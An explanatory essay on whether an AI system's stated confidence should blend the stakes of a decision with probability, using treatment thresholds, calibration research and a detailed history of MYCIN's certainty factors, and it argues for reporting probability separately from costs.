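# Should an AI system's stated confidence reflect the stakes of a decision, or only its uncertainty?

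## Probability, stakes and the threshold for acting

When an AI system answers a question or suggests a diagnosis, it often states how confident it is, using a number such as "70%" or a word such as "probably". People use this stated confidence both to judge whether the claim is true and to decide what to do. A claim that is probably false may still be worth acting on, so designers have to choose whether stated confidence should report only how likely the claim is to be true or also reflect how serious a mistake would be. The developers of MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, combined likelihood and stakes in a single number, the certainty factor.

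Suppose a patient with severe burns has a 10% chance of being infected with the bacterium *Pseudomonas*. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by MYCIN's developers, describes the organism as particularly aggressive, often fatal and resistant to most common antibiotics. Suppose also that treating an uninfected patient does 1 unit of harm, through side effects and wasted drugs, and that leaving an infected patient untreated does 19. All these numbers are invented for illustration. No further test is available, and the doctor must decide whether to treat.

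The 10% is the predictive uncertainty, the probability that the patient has *Pseudomonas* given the evidence. The 1 and the 19 are the stakes, the losses from the two mistakes the doctor could make.

### The action threshold

Of 100 patients like this one, ten have the infection. Treating all of them wastes ninety treatments, for a loss of 90 units, while treating none of them misses ten infections, for a loss of 190. Treating everyone therefore leads to less than half the loss, even though nine treatments in ten do no good.

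Per patient, the expected cost (each possible cost multiplied by its probability, then added up) is 0.9 units for treating and 1.9 for not treating. Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, gives the general form. Call the probability of disease P, the cost of a missed case B and the cost of a needless treatment C. Not treating costs P × B on average, and treating costs (1 − P) × C. The two are equal when

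P × B = (1 − P) × C, which gives P = C / (B + C).

This is the action threshold, and for the burned patient it is 1 / (19 + 1), or 5%. The doctor should treat at a 10% probability of infection but hold off at 3%, since treating would then do 0.97 units of harm on average and waiting only 0.57. A doctor who treats at 10% can still correctly believe that the infection is probably absent.

Decision theorists usually put the same reasoning in terms of utility, a number for how good or bad an outcome is to the person deciding. An action's expected utility is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities, and the theory recommends the action with the highest expected utility. Pauker and Kassirer applied this to treatment decisions in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) defines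 the benefit B in their model as the difference in utility between treating and not treating a patient who has the disease, and the harm H as the difference between not treating and treating a patient who doesn't have it. The threshold is 1 / (1 + B/H), which is again 5% when B is 19 and H is 1.

B is a difference, so it includes only the damage that treatment prevents. If the drug did nothing against *Pseudomonas*, B would be zero and the threshold would rise to 100%, however deadly the infection. The severity of a disease is therefore not the same as the stakes of a decision about it.

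Utilities should come from the person who will live with the outcome, but they are hard to elicit. *Uncertainty and Decisions in Medical Informatics* (Szolovits, 1995) describes the standard method, a hypothetical lottery. On a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1000, the patient is offered a choice between living without a foot for certain and a gamble that gives full health with probability p and death otherwise. If the patient is indifferent at p = 0.85, life without the foot is worth 850. However, people's answers shift with the wording of the question, and some people cannot value a condition until they face it.

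The threshold for treatment also varies between patients. Suppose a second burned patient, with the same 10% chance of infection, has reacted badly to antibiotics before and counts a needless course as 3 units. This patient's threshold is 3 / (19 + 3), about 14%, so it is better to wait. A system that has never asked about the reaction can estimate the probability correctly and still wrongly recommend antibiotics.

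The threshold also depends on the available options. If the doctor can order a test, there are two cut-offs instead of one, and Kohn derives both. Suppose the test costs 0.1 units, catches 90% of infections and gives a false alarm in 10% of uninfected patients. Kohn's formulas then give cut-offs of about 1.2% and 29%. The doctor should do nothing below the lower cut-off, treat at once above the higher one, and test first in between. The first burned patient should now have the test, even though the probability of infection is still 10%.

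### Calibration

This arithmetic assumes that the system's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often its claims turn out true. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) gives the usual example that about 80% of the answers stated with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. For the burned patient, calibration means that about one in ten patients rated at 10% has the infection.

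Wang and Zhang separate calibration from ranking, the ability to give correct answers higher scores than incorrect ones. A system can have either without the other. One that halved every probability would still rank patients correctly, but it would report 4% for a patient whose true risk was 8%, and a doctor with a 5% threshold would wrongly send that patient away. If a tenth of all burned patients had the infection, a system that reported 10% for every one of them would be perfectly calibrated but would not help tell them apart. A threshold needs both properties, and a designer who moves the number for reasons other than evidence puts calibration at risk.

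### Four possible outputs

A system that assesses the burned patient could show the doctor a probability, a severity, a recommendation, or a blended score, which combines the probability of a claim and the stakes of acting on it in a single number. The simplest blended score is the probability multiplied by the harm of a missed infection. The table compares the burned patient with another whose possible infection is milder but much more likely. For both patients, a needless treatment does 1 unit of harm.

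| Output | Burned patient | Patient with a mild infection |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of infection | 10% | 95% |
| Severity (cost if missed) | 19 | 2 |
| Recommendation | Treat | Treat |
| Blended score (probability × severity) | 1.9 | 1.9 |

A doctor who saw only the last two rows could not tell these patients apart. The doctor would need to tell them apart after writing the prescription, because the burned patient's symptoms probably have some other cause that someone should look for.

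A score of 1.9 is clearly not a probability, but a blended score on a probability scale is harder to interpret. If a system prints "60%" for the burned patient because *Pseudomonas* is so dangerous, a reader can't tell how much of that figure came from the evidence and how much from the danger. A recommendation doesn't have this problem, since everyone expects advice to depend on what is at stake.

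Computer security provides an example of reporting severity and probability separately. A guide from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, explains two scores for software flaws. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System measures how severe a flaw is, and its documentation warns against using it alone to assess risk. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that anyone will try to exploit the flaw within 30 days. A security team can use both scores to decide what to repair first.

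### Doubt about the probability itself

A doctor might say "10%, but on thin evidence". The caveat describes the quality of the evidence, not the stakes or, directly, the patient. In *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) call doubt about a fact direct uncertainty and doubt about the quality of the underlying evidence indirect uncertainty. In a criminal trial, uncertainty about whether the accused is guilty is direct, while uncertainty about whether the forensic expert is competent is indirect.

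Szolovits shows the difference with fractions. Estimates of 1/2 and 500/1000 have the same value, but a single contrary case moves the first to 1/3 and barely changes the second. Likewise, a 10% estimate based on one infection among ten earlier patients rises to 18% if the next patient is infected, while a 10% estimate based on a hundred infections among a thousand rises to 10.1%.

If the doctor must either treat now or not at all, thin evidence should not change the decision. Suppose the doctor thinks the true rate for such patients is equally likely to be 2% or 18%. The average is 10%, so treating is still better, with an expected loss of 0.9 compared with 1.9 for not treating. Thin evidence matters when the doctor can gather more. Learning which rate was correct would let the doctor hold off in the 2% case, reducing the expected loss by an average of 0.3 units per patient. Investigating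 is therefore worthwhile if it adds less than that to the loss. A system that lowered its 10% to 4% to signal thin evidence would hide the reason to investigate and lead the doctor to wrongly withhold treatment.

US intelligence agencies require analysts to express the two kinds of doubt separately. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, ties phrases to percentages, so "very unlikely" means 5 to 20%. Analysts use a separate "confidence level" to describe the basis for a judgment, including the quantity and quality of its sources, and they must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The National Intelligence University reports that when assessments did combine them, senior readers' questions showed that they were confused. The burned patient's infection is "very unlikely" on this scale, but the doctor should still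 treat it.

### What counts as stated confidence today

Many machine-learning systems sort inputs into classes and compute a score from the probability they assign to each class. That score is stated confidence if an interface shows it beside the answer. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes how language models can also express uncertainty in their own text, as a percentage or a phrase like "highly likely". Hedges such as "possibly" count too, even when no one has asked for a confidence estimate.

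A language model also assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), but users rarely see these. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared such hidden signals with stated ones in 23 open models. On multiple-choice questions, the token probabilities were the best calibrated and the stated percentages the worst. The percentages tended to be multiples of five and sometimes fell below 25% on questions with four options, where a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. In a smaller check without answer options, hedges did better than token probabilities. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, so the ranking may not hold for the leading commercial systems.

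Terranova and colleagues scored the hedges by asking native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence each phrase conveyed. In English, the two bounds were about 23 percentage points apart on average. A phrase that imprecise is of little use near a 5% threshold, where the doctor has to tell a 3% probability from a 10% one.

A model's stated confidence can differ from its predictive uncertainty even when the stakes play no part. Wang and Zhang warn that reported confidence may reflect a learned style of communication. A high number might come from strong evidence or from a habit of sounding sure.

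### The two positions

One position is that stated confidence should reflect only the probability, and that the stakes should enter only when someone sets a threshold for acting. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) test language models on this basis in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* A model gains 1 point for a correct answer, loses λ points for a wrong one and scores 0 if it declines to answer. The researchers treat its stated confidence as its estimate of the chance of being correct, and the penalty affects only the threshold for answering, λ / (1 + λ). The model should answer when it is at least 50% sure if the penalty is 1, and at least 95% sure if the penalty is 19. A model that is 70% sure should therefore answer in the first case and decline in the second, but report 70% both times. The same number can then serve users who face different stakes, and anyone can check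 it against what happens. Keeping the stakes out of the number also avoids counting the danger twice. If a system raised a 3% chance of *Pseudomonas* to 12% because the infection kills, a doctor using a 5% treatment threshold that already reflected that danger would treat a patient who was better left untreated.

The opposing view is that a stated confidence should be judged by the decisions it leads to. Few readers have a 5% threshold in mind. Djulbegovic and colleagues concede that clinicians have not widely used the threshold model, and that its thresholds have typically looked implausibly far from the ones doctors act on. A doctor who reads "10%" may take it to mean "no", and an infected patient may die untreated when a higher number would have led to treatment. MYCIN's developers gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight in their rules so that it would be properly considered in decisions about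 therapy. Some of them also preferred a single number per rule because a theoretically sounder scheme would have required experts to estimate two or more. On this view, if users will read only one number and do no arithmetic with it, the designer should make that number reflect the danger as well as the probability.

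## How MYCIN's certainty factors mixed belief with cost and benefit

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on which antibiotics to give patients with serious infections. It first covered blood infections and later meningitis as well. *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) collects the project's papers and adds new chapters looking back on the work. Doctors often have to choose drugs before a laboratory has identified the organism, so the program had to reason from incomplete evidence. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* breaks its task into four steps: decide which organisms are causing significant disease, work out their likely identity, list the drugs that might work, and pick the best.

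MYCIN's medical knowledge was stored as if-then rules, about 200 in 1975 and almost 500 three years later. The team got these rules from infectious-disease specialists by discussing difficult cases with them. One rule concludes that an organism is a streptococcus if it stains gram-positive, is round and grows in chains. The specialists rarely regarded such conclusions as certain, and used phrases like "suggests" and "lends credence to", so most rules carried a certainty factor (CF), a number for the strength of the inference. The streptococcus rule had a CF of 0.7.

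When MYCIN showed doctors a rule in English, it described a CF of 0.8 or more as "strongly suggestive evidence", a CF from 0.4 up to 0.8 as "suggestive evidence" and a lower one as "weakly suggestive evidence", with the number in brackets. Doctors could also qualify their own answers with a whole number from −10 to 10, which the program divided by ten. Shortliffe writes that whole numbers made answering simpler and discouraged people from comparing the figure with a probability.

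### How the numbers worked

A CF runs from −1, when the hypothesis is certainly false, to 1, when it is certainly true. At 0 there is either no evidence or an even balance. The CF is the difference between a measure of belief (MB) and a measure of disbelief (MD), which Shortliffe and Buchanan defined in terms of probability. Write P(h) for the probability of a hypothesis before a finding and P(h|e) for its probability afterwards. If the finding raises the probability, then

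MB = (P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h)),

which is the share of the remaining doubt that the finding removes. If it lowers the probability, then

MD = (P(h) − P(h|e)) / P(h),

which is the share of the existing belief that it removes. A finding that raised the burned patient's 10% chance of *Pseudomonas* to 55% would have an MB of 0.45 / 0.9, or 0.5. One that lowered it to 4% would have an MD of 0.06 / 0.1, or 0.6. For most rules the specialists did none of this arithmetic and simply gave a CF that seemed right to them.

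Shortliffe gives an example of a rule at work. MYCIN has concluded that an organism is gram-negative with a CF of 1.0, rod-shaped with 0.8 and aerobic with 0.6. A rule assigns organisms with all three features to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria, with a CF of 0.8. The program takes the weakest of the three inputs, 0.6, and multiplies it by the rule's 0.8 to get 0.48. Now suppose that a second rule supports the same conclusion with a CF of 0.5. Two positive CFs, X and Y, combine as

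X + Y × (1 − X),

so the total is 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.74. The second rule has removed half of the doubt that the first one left.

When evidence conflicted, MYCIN originally totalled each side and subtracted the opposing total from the supporting one. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes the problem with this method. Eight or nine supporting rules could bring the measure of belief to 0.999, but a single opposing rule at 0.8 would cut the result to 0.199. Around 1977, the team adopted Bill van Melle's new formula for combining certainty factors of opposite sign, (X + Y) / (1 − min(|X|, |Y|)), which gives more than 0.99 in the same case.

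The fall to 0.199 was harmful because MYCIN treated any conclusion with a CF of 0.2 or less as unknown. A rule that needed the organism's identity would fail, as if no one had found any evidence. Shortliffe reports that the team selected the 0.2 threshold empirically. The developers later explained that it kept the program from pursuing weak leads and asking the doctor pointless questions. They applied the same threshold to every organism, however dangerous.

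### What went into a certainty factor

By its formal definition, a certainty factor (CF) describes only evidence. Some of MYCIN's CFs fit this definition, such as those in the rule relating a patient's age to the likely cause of meningitis, which came from published studies of how often each disease occurs. But *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* acknowledges that most CFs were "a mixture of probabilistic and cost/benefit reasoning", and that critics had complained of utilities "buried" inside them.

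The developers' example is the rule that suggests treating burned patients for *Pseudomonas*. The rule leaves out several other organisms that can also infect burns. It gives *Pseudomonas* extra weight partly because the organism resists common antibiotics. A doctor who fails to consider an ordinary organism may still cure the infection by luck, with a drug chosen for something else. That seldom happens with *Pseudomonas*, so overlooking it does more harm.

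The team also wrote rules that applied only when an organism was already suspected. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* gives three uses for them, one of which is to give a suspected organism more weight in the choice of therapy because failing to treat it is so risky. Under Rule 40, if the culture comes from blood, *Pseudomonas* is already suspected, and the patient has a characteristic kind of skin lesion, the program concludes with a CF of 0.8 that the organism is *Pseudomonas*.

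The developers described this rule in two ways. In Shortliffe's account from the mid-1970s, an expert said that the lesions would increase his belief that the organism was *Pseudomonas*, so the 0.8 represents evidence. In the 1984 chapter, the same lesions give "even greater importance" to the conclusion, and the rule is an example of how the team handled utilities. Both accounts may be true, since the lesions are good evidence and the organism is dangerous. But since the developers themselves described the number both as a measure of belief and as a measure of importance, a doctor reading "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" was unlikely to know which it was.

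The fixed cutoff helps explain why the CF came to reflect the danger of missing an infection. Suppose the burned patient's symptoms justify a CF of 0.15 for *Pseudomonas*. That is below the cutoff, so the program drops the organism. Because a missed infection is so harmful, the doctor's threshold for treating it should be low. The designers could account for this by lowering the cutoff for dangerous organisms, or by keeping the cutoff and raising the CF to, say, 0.3. The team discussed letting individual rules change the cutoff but never implemented it.

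Lowering the cutoff and raising the CF would both put *Pseudomonas* on the treatment list. Lowering the cutoff leaves the CF for the organism's identity at 0.15, but raising the CF to 0.3 makes every later rule that uses the identity pass on twice the support that the evidence warrants. The increases also accumulate. Three rules that each deserve a CF of 0.1 combine to 0.27, but if a rule writer doubles each one because the organism is deadly, they combine to 0.49.

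CFs also included a third ingredient, how "flaky" the developers considered a rule to be. A CF of 0.2 could mean that a finding raised the probability by fairly precisely 20%, or that the rule writer thought there was some connection but was only 20% sure of it. Some rule writers could have stated their confidence separately, for instance by saying they were 90% confident that the strength of a link was 0.5, but the model had no place to record the 90%.

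Three rules could all have a certainty factor (CF) of 0.4 for different reasons. In the first, the evidence is worth 0.4. In the second, it is worth 0.2, but the writer has doubled it because the organism is deadly. In the third, the writer thinks it is worth 0.8 but has halved it out of doubt. A new study of how often the disease occurs should change the first number, a better treatment might change the second, and a colleague's confirmation should raise the third. Someone maintaining the rules years later could not tell which was which. MYCIN's drug rules did go out of date. Shortliffe's original list of drugs for *Pseudomonas* dates from 1974, and according to an editor's note, the team later added amikacin and tobramycin, which had become available since. Whether the burn rule's CF should also have changed depends on how much of it reflected the drugs of 1974, which no one had recorded.

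### IDENT and COVERFOR

The team came close to separating the two questions in February 1976, in emails reprinted in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*. Victor Yu was writing the meningitis rules with much smaller CFs than anyone before him, in steps of 0.05. One such rule could not bring a hypothesis above the cutoff on its own. Four findings worth 0.05 each combine to 0.19, which counts as unknown, and a fifth brings the total to 0.23, above the cutoff. Bill Clancey, then a student on the project, objected that he could not understand how something could be evidence yet too weak to count as knowledge.

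Carli Scott summarised the meeting that had started the argument. Shortliffe accepted Yu's numbers on the assumption that the team would separate two of the program's parameters. IDENT stood for the identity of an organism, and COVERFOR for the organisms that treatment should cover. Shortliffe thought a cutoff made sense for COVERFOR because covering an organism is a yes-or-no decision. He argued that clinicians work in much the same way, collecting small clues until there are enough to justify covering an organism, whatever the laboratory evidence suggests. Buchanan wanted the parameters separated as soon as possible, partly because this would clarify the basis for the program's recommendations.

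Shortliffe's description of the 1975 program already lists COVERFOR as a parameter beside IDENT, and the rule that starts every consultation requires the program to consider organisms that need treatment even though no culture has grown them. The later meningitis rules kept the distinction. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* includes one that applies when there is only circumstantial evidence and assigns a CF to each of several organisms. By 1981, MYCIN's output to doctors included a statement that its recommendations covered both very likely organisms and less likely ones whose presence would significantly affect the choice of drugs.

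The team had therefore separated the question of fact from the question of what to treat, but both answers were still CFs, and the 1984 chapter describes most CFs as mixtures of belief with cost and benefit. The mixing matters less for COVERFOR, since a statement that treatment should cover *Pseudomonas* is advice. The same applies to the burn rule, which the developers describe as suggesting treatment. Rule 40 is harder to defend, because its conclusion is about the organism's identity.

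In the same exchange, Jan Aikins worried that defining CFs rigorously would be "inviting disagreement" from doctors elsewhere, who might then refuse to use the program. Yu replied that this was an advantage because lives were at stake, and the team needed to know if a doctor on the East Coast had data against one of its CFs. Yu's argument works only if a CF is a claim about evidence. If it also reflects costs and benefits, two doctors who agree on how often burned patients have *Pseudomonas*, but disagree about how much harm an unnecessary antibiotic does, would give the burn rule different CFs, and no data on infections could show which was right.

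### Coarser numbers, same drugs

In 1976 Clancey argued that changing the CFs by 0.2 in either direction made no difference to which rules succeeded, as long as the CFs stayed above the cutoff. Yu replied that this was certainly untrue of his meningitis rules. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much the exact values mattered by rounding every rule's CF to a coarser scale and rerunning ten meningitis cases.

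| Values allowed for positive CFs | Same organism list | Different organism list | Different therapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 0.2 … 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0.2, 0.4 … 1 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 | 9 | 3 |

The last column counts cases that are also in the column before it. On the coarsest scale, nine of the ten organism lists changed but only three of the prescriptions did. That scale was especially distorting because the specialists had favoured CFs of 0.8 and 0.2, which it changed to 1 (certainty) and 0.

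The developers say the prescriptions were stable because one drug often works against many organisms. MYCIN also looked for such drugs. Clancey's *Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm* describes the choice of therapy as an optimisation problem of covering all the organisms with as few drugs as possible. If the prescription already includes a broad antibiotic, adding or removing an organism that it kills changes nothing. The developers also point out that MYCIN's chains of reasoning were short and that often only one rule bore on a conclusion, so errors had little chance to build up.

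The experiment gives only weak support for the idea that blending was harmless, because rounding raises some CFs and lowers others, regardless of the organism. A rule writer who adds weight for danger always raises the CF, and does so for the same few organisms. The 1979 runs did not test blending, which would have required removing the extra weight from *Pseudomonas* and similar organisms and comparing the prescriptions. If anything, the result weakens the case for putting the danger into the CF. A prescription that stays the same under such crude rounding would probably also stay the same without a modest boost, except where the boost carries an organism over the 0.2 cutoff.

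The organism lists better show what happens when people read the numbers. A doctor who wanted only a prescription could usually ignore the precision of the CFs, but one who wanted a diagnosis would have got a different one in nine out of ten cases on the coarsest scale, and in three out of ten on a scale with steps of 0.2.

### The blinded evaluation

MYCIN's prescriptions were good by the standards of human specialists. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, first published in 1979) used the same ten cases, which a physician unfamiliar with the program's methods had chosen to be varied and difficult. MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions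 then rated all hundred prescriptions without knowing that one prescriber was a computer program.

The raters found MYCIN's therapy acceptable in 65% of their assessments. The faculty members averaged 55.5%, and the best reached 62.5%, two fewer acceptable ratings than MYCIN out of 80. The student got 30%. A majority of raters accepted MYCIN's choice in seven cases and the treatment actually given also in seven, compared with an average of 4.4 for the faculty. MYCIN never missed a treatable organism, and neither did three of the faculty members or the doctors who had treated the patients. But the treating doctors had relied on broad coverage. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

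A system whose certainty factors mixed belief with cost and benefit could give excellent advice, at least on ten cases of one disease. But the raters judged prescriptions and never saw a certainty factor. In all three cases where MYCIN did not win a majority, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and at least half of the raters preferred two drugs. If the extra weight for dangerous organisms was meant to guard against undertreatment, it did not eliminate that error.

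### Belief and change in belief

Critics also found a confusion in the CF that was unrelated to costs. Its formal definition measures how much a finding changes belief, but a doctor choosing a drug needs to know how likely the infection is given all the evidence.

Adams's critique *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, first published in 1976, shows that certainty factors and probabilities can rank hypotheses in opposite orders. Suppose evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 80% to 90% and of another from 20% to 80%. The first is still more probable, but the evidence has removed only half of the remaining doubt about it, for a CF of 0.5, compared with three-quarters for the second, for a CF of 0.75. A program that selects the highest CF would pick the less probable hypothesis.

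Adams also found that much of the model was ordinary probability theory with hidden assumptions. The formula for combining two supporting rules follows from probability theory if the findings are independent, both among all patients and among those with the disease. This assumption severely restricts the values the rules can take. For a disease with a prior probability of 1 in 11, if one finding has a measure of belief of 0.7, a second independent finding cannot go much above 0.035 without pushing the probability of disease past 100%. The specialists who supplied the CFs had no way of noticing this. Clancey had the same difficulty with invented rules about whether to carry an umbrella. A forecast of a 20% chance of rain counted 0.1 in favour of rain, many clouds counted 0.1, and summer counted 0.9 against. The formula then in use combined them to −0.71, while Clancey's own judgment, given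 all three facts, was 0.5.

In 1986 Eric Horvitz and David Heckerman identified a mismatch between the numbers MYCIN's specialists gave and the way the program used them. The specialists had stated how sure they were of a conclusion given the evidence, which is an absolute belief, but the program combined their answers as if each were a change in belief. For example, if 70% of patients have a condition and a finding is unrelated to it, a specialist who is asked how certain the condition is, given the finding, can truthfully answer 0.7. The correct certainty factor is 0, because the finding changes nothing. If the program uses 0.7 instead, two such findings combine to 0.91.

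The mistake did little harm when MYCIN was identifying organisms, because each organism was improbable at the start. If a finding raises the probability from 1% to 70%, the measure of belief is 0.697, almost the same as the final probability. The developers made this point, and added that the program used the same model for yes-or-no questions, where one of the two answers must start with a probability of at least 50%.

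Heckerman also offered a reading of the CF that made sense of the combining formulas. It rests on the likelihood ratio, λ, which is the probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The CF is then

(λ − 1) / λ when λ is 1 or more, and λ − 1 when λ is less than 1.

A finding that is twice as common in infected patients as in others has a λ of 2 and a CF of 0.5. Two such findings, if independent, have a joint λ of 4 and a CF of 0.75, which is what MYCIN's formula gives for 0.5 and 0.5. If one finding has a λ of 2 and the other has a λ of 0.8, the product is 1.6 and the CF is 0.375, which is what van Melle's formula for conflicting evidence gives for 0.5 and −0.2.

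The original definition cannot provide this consistency, because it gives the same finding different values depending on the patient's starting probability. A finding with a λ of 5 raises a 10% probability to 36%, which gives a measure of belief of 0.29. It raises a 50% probability to 83%, which gives a measure of 0.67. Yet a rule has only one CF, whether the program applies it first or last. On Heckerman's reading, the value is 0.8 in both cases.

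Raising a CF because an organism is dangerous overstates the likelihood ratio. Suppose a sign is twice as common in burned patients with *Pseudomonas* as in those without it, which warrants a CF of 0.5, but the rule writer assigns 0.8. The rule then implies that the sign is five times as common, which hospital records would contradict. For the patient who started at 10%, the implied probability is 36% instead of 18%. The doctor would treat at either figure, but the higher one makes other causes of the symptoms look less likely than they are.

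### The defence of a single number

The developers knew about most of these problems early. In January 1976 Shortliffe wrote an internal memo that described five alternatives to the CF model and recommended seriously considering one that would have used prior probabilities as well as CFs. The team never built it. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* attributes this partly to lack of time, but mainly to the fact that MYCIN was already making excellent decisions. Using one number per rule also saved the specialists work. About 440 rules had CFs, so a second estimate for each would have required hundreds more judgments from busy doctors, many of them about quantities that no one had measured. The developers say that where good data existed, a rule writer would have had actual probabilities and would not have needed a one-number scheme.

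Patrick Suppes, a philosopher on Shortliffe's thesis committee, had asked early on whether the model was supposed to describe how doctors do think or how they ought to. The team answered that they wanted a program that reached good decisions and that doctors could understand, not a model of either kind. By that standard, the evaluation was a success. Even Adams, who thought the model would fail in other fields, accepted that its flaws did little harm in a program with short chains of reasoning and simple hypotheses.

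This is a strong argument against asking for a prior probability with every rule, but a weaker one for hiding the stakes. The danger of missing *Pseudomonas* depends on the organism and its treatment, so the team could have recorded it once per organism without adjusting the CFs of individual rules. MYCIN already stored something similar for drugs. The specialists had ranked them from 1 to 10 for relative efficacy, apart from the probability that a given organism would be sensitive to them. For *Pseudomonas* at Stanford, the laboratory put that probability at 96% for gentamicin and 65% for carbenicillin. The program therefore kept frequencies separate from value judgments when it chose drugs, and the specialists managed to supply both.

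The CF model spread well beyond MYCIN. *The Certainty-Factor Model*, an encyclopedia article by Heckerman, calls it the standard approach to uncertainty in rule-based systems. Shortliffe later joined the model's critics. *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which he wrote with Heckerman, describes the model's theoretical and practical limitations and argues that belief networks overcome many of them. A belief network represents uncertain facts and the probabilistic links between them, while a separate calculation accounts for the consequences of error. Heckerman and Horvitz used this arrangement in Pathfinder, a system for diagnosing lymph node diseases.

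## The case for reporting probability alone

Users of an AI system face different stakes, and each of them needs the probability to decide well. This is the basic argument for separating probability from consequences, as Pathfinder did, and showing users the plain probability. A number that already includes one person's stakes will mislead someone whose stakes differ, and it is harder to check and to combine with other evidence.

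A blended score on a probability scale makes this concrete. Write p for the probability of infection and w for the weight that the designer gives to the danger of missing it. One simple blend is

s = wp / (wp + 1 − p),

which multiplies the odds of infection, p / (1 − p), by w. For the burned patient, a missed infection costs 19 units and a needless treatment costs 1, so a designer might set w to 19. A 10% chance of infection then becomes 1.9 / (1.9 + 0.9), or 0.68. A 5% chance, which is the threshold for treating this patient, becomes exactly 0.5. A doctor who treats whenever the score is above 0.5 will therefore choose correctly for every patient with these stakes, without doing any arithmetic.

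### Users with different stakes

Suppose another burned patient has the same 10% chance of infection but tolerates the drug badly, so that a needless course does 6 units of harm. The threshold for treating is 6 / (19 + 6), or 24%, so the doctor should wait. Treating would do 5.4 units of harm on average, and waiting only 1.9. But the system shows 0.68, which is above the threshold, so the doctor treats and the patient is 3.5 units worse off on average.

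| Probability of infection | Blended score (w = 19) | Typical patient (threshold 5%) | Drug-sensitive patient (threshold 24%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.28 | Wait | Wait |
| 10% | 0.68 | Treat | Wait |
| 30% | 0.89 | Treat | Treat |

Weather forecasters have the same problem, because one forecast goes to many people. ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, compares users by their cost-loss ratio, the cost of a precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. This ratio is the user's action threshold. For users with very high or very low ratios, the centre's single best forecast was no more useful than long-run climate averages. Its ensemble forecast, which estimates probabilities by running the model many times, was more valuable than the single forecast at every ratio. The ensemble is a different forecasting system, so reporting probabilities does not explain the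 whole difference, but ECMWF also found that adding a range of probabilities to the single forecast made it more valuable. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued on similar grounds that scientists should report probabilities and leave decisions to others.

Even if the system learned each user's stakes, no single weight would suit all of a user's decisions. One doctor may use the same figure to decide whether to prescribe, whether to take another culture and whether to move the patient to a single room. Each decision has its own threshold, so a weight that suits the prescription will be wrong for the others.

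### Judging probability and value separately

A decision depends on both probabilities and preferences, and often different people know about each. A laboratory can supply infection rates, for example, while only the patient can say how much the side effects matter. Henrion, Breese and Horvitz (1991), in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, describe judging the two separately as "divide and conquer". It replaces a hard judgment about what to do with easier ones about probabilities and preferences, and decision theory shows how to combine them.

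Some specialists would object that, after treating hundreds of burned patients, they may have a better feel for when to treat than for either number. Henrion and colleagues describe a study of motorcycle repair that tested this kind of expertise. Expert mechanics estimated how long each engine part takes to test and the probability that it was at fault. The researchers used these estimates to calculate the quickest order of testing, which starts with the part that has the lowest ratio of time to probability. A part that takes two minutes to test and is at fault 20% of the time should come before one that takes ten minutes and is at fault half the time. In a simulation, the calculated order took about 20% less time than the orders the same mechanics suggested. Using the mechanics' own estimates favours the calculated order, but it kept its advantage even when those estimates contained substantial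 errors.

The article also compares two programs for treating root disease in apple orchards. One recommended fungicide when a fungal infection seemed likely. The other included a model of the orchardist's costs, and in one case its analysis showed that the treatment was barely worthwhile. The expert whose knowledge went into that program disagreed at first, but changed his mind after going through the analysis. If the program had combined likelihood and danger into a single number, he would have had no analysis to examine. The program with the cost model took more effort to build but covered a wider range of cases.

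### Undoing the blend

A user who knows the weight w can recover the probability p from the score s with p = s / (s + w(1 − s)), which turns 0.68 back into 10%. A user who doesn't know the weight can't do this, because a score of 0.68 corresponds to a probability of about 30% if the designer set w to 5 and about 4% if the designer set it to 50. Both patients need treatment at 30%, but neither does at 4%.

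Publishing the weight would solve the problem, but users would then have to do algebra to recover the probability the system already had. If the weight varied by disease, they would need a list of weights. If a language model had learned to express more confidence about dangerous possibilities, there would be no weight to publish.

Users who know their own threshold also count the danger twice if they apply it to the blended score, once through the score and once through the threshold. Suppose the typical patient's risk is only 2%. The doctor should wait, since the expected loss is 0.98 units from treating and 0.38 from waiting. But the blended score is 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.98), or 0.28, so a doctor who compares it with the correct 5% threshold will treat. The score reaches 5% when the true probability is just 1 in 362, so the doctor is acting as if a missed infection were 361 (19 × 19) times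 as bad as a needless treatment.

The designer could tell doctors to ignore their own thresholds and treat whenever the score is above 0.5. This works for the typical patient, but for the drug-sensitive one the correct cut-off on the blended scale is 0.86, and nobody can calculate that without knowing w. A score that comes with that instruction is a recommendation, so the system might as well present it as a recommendation.

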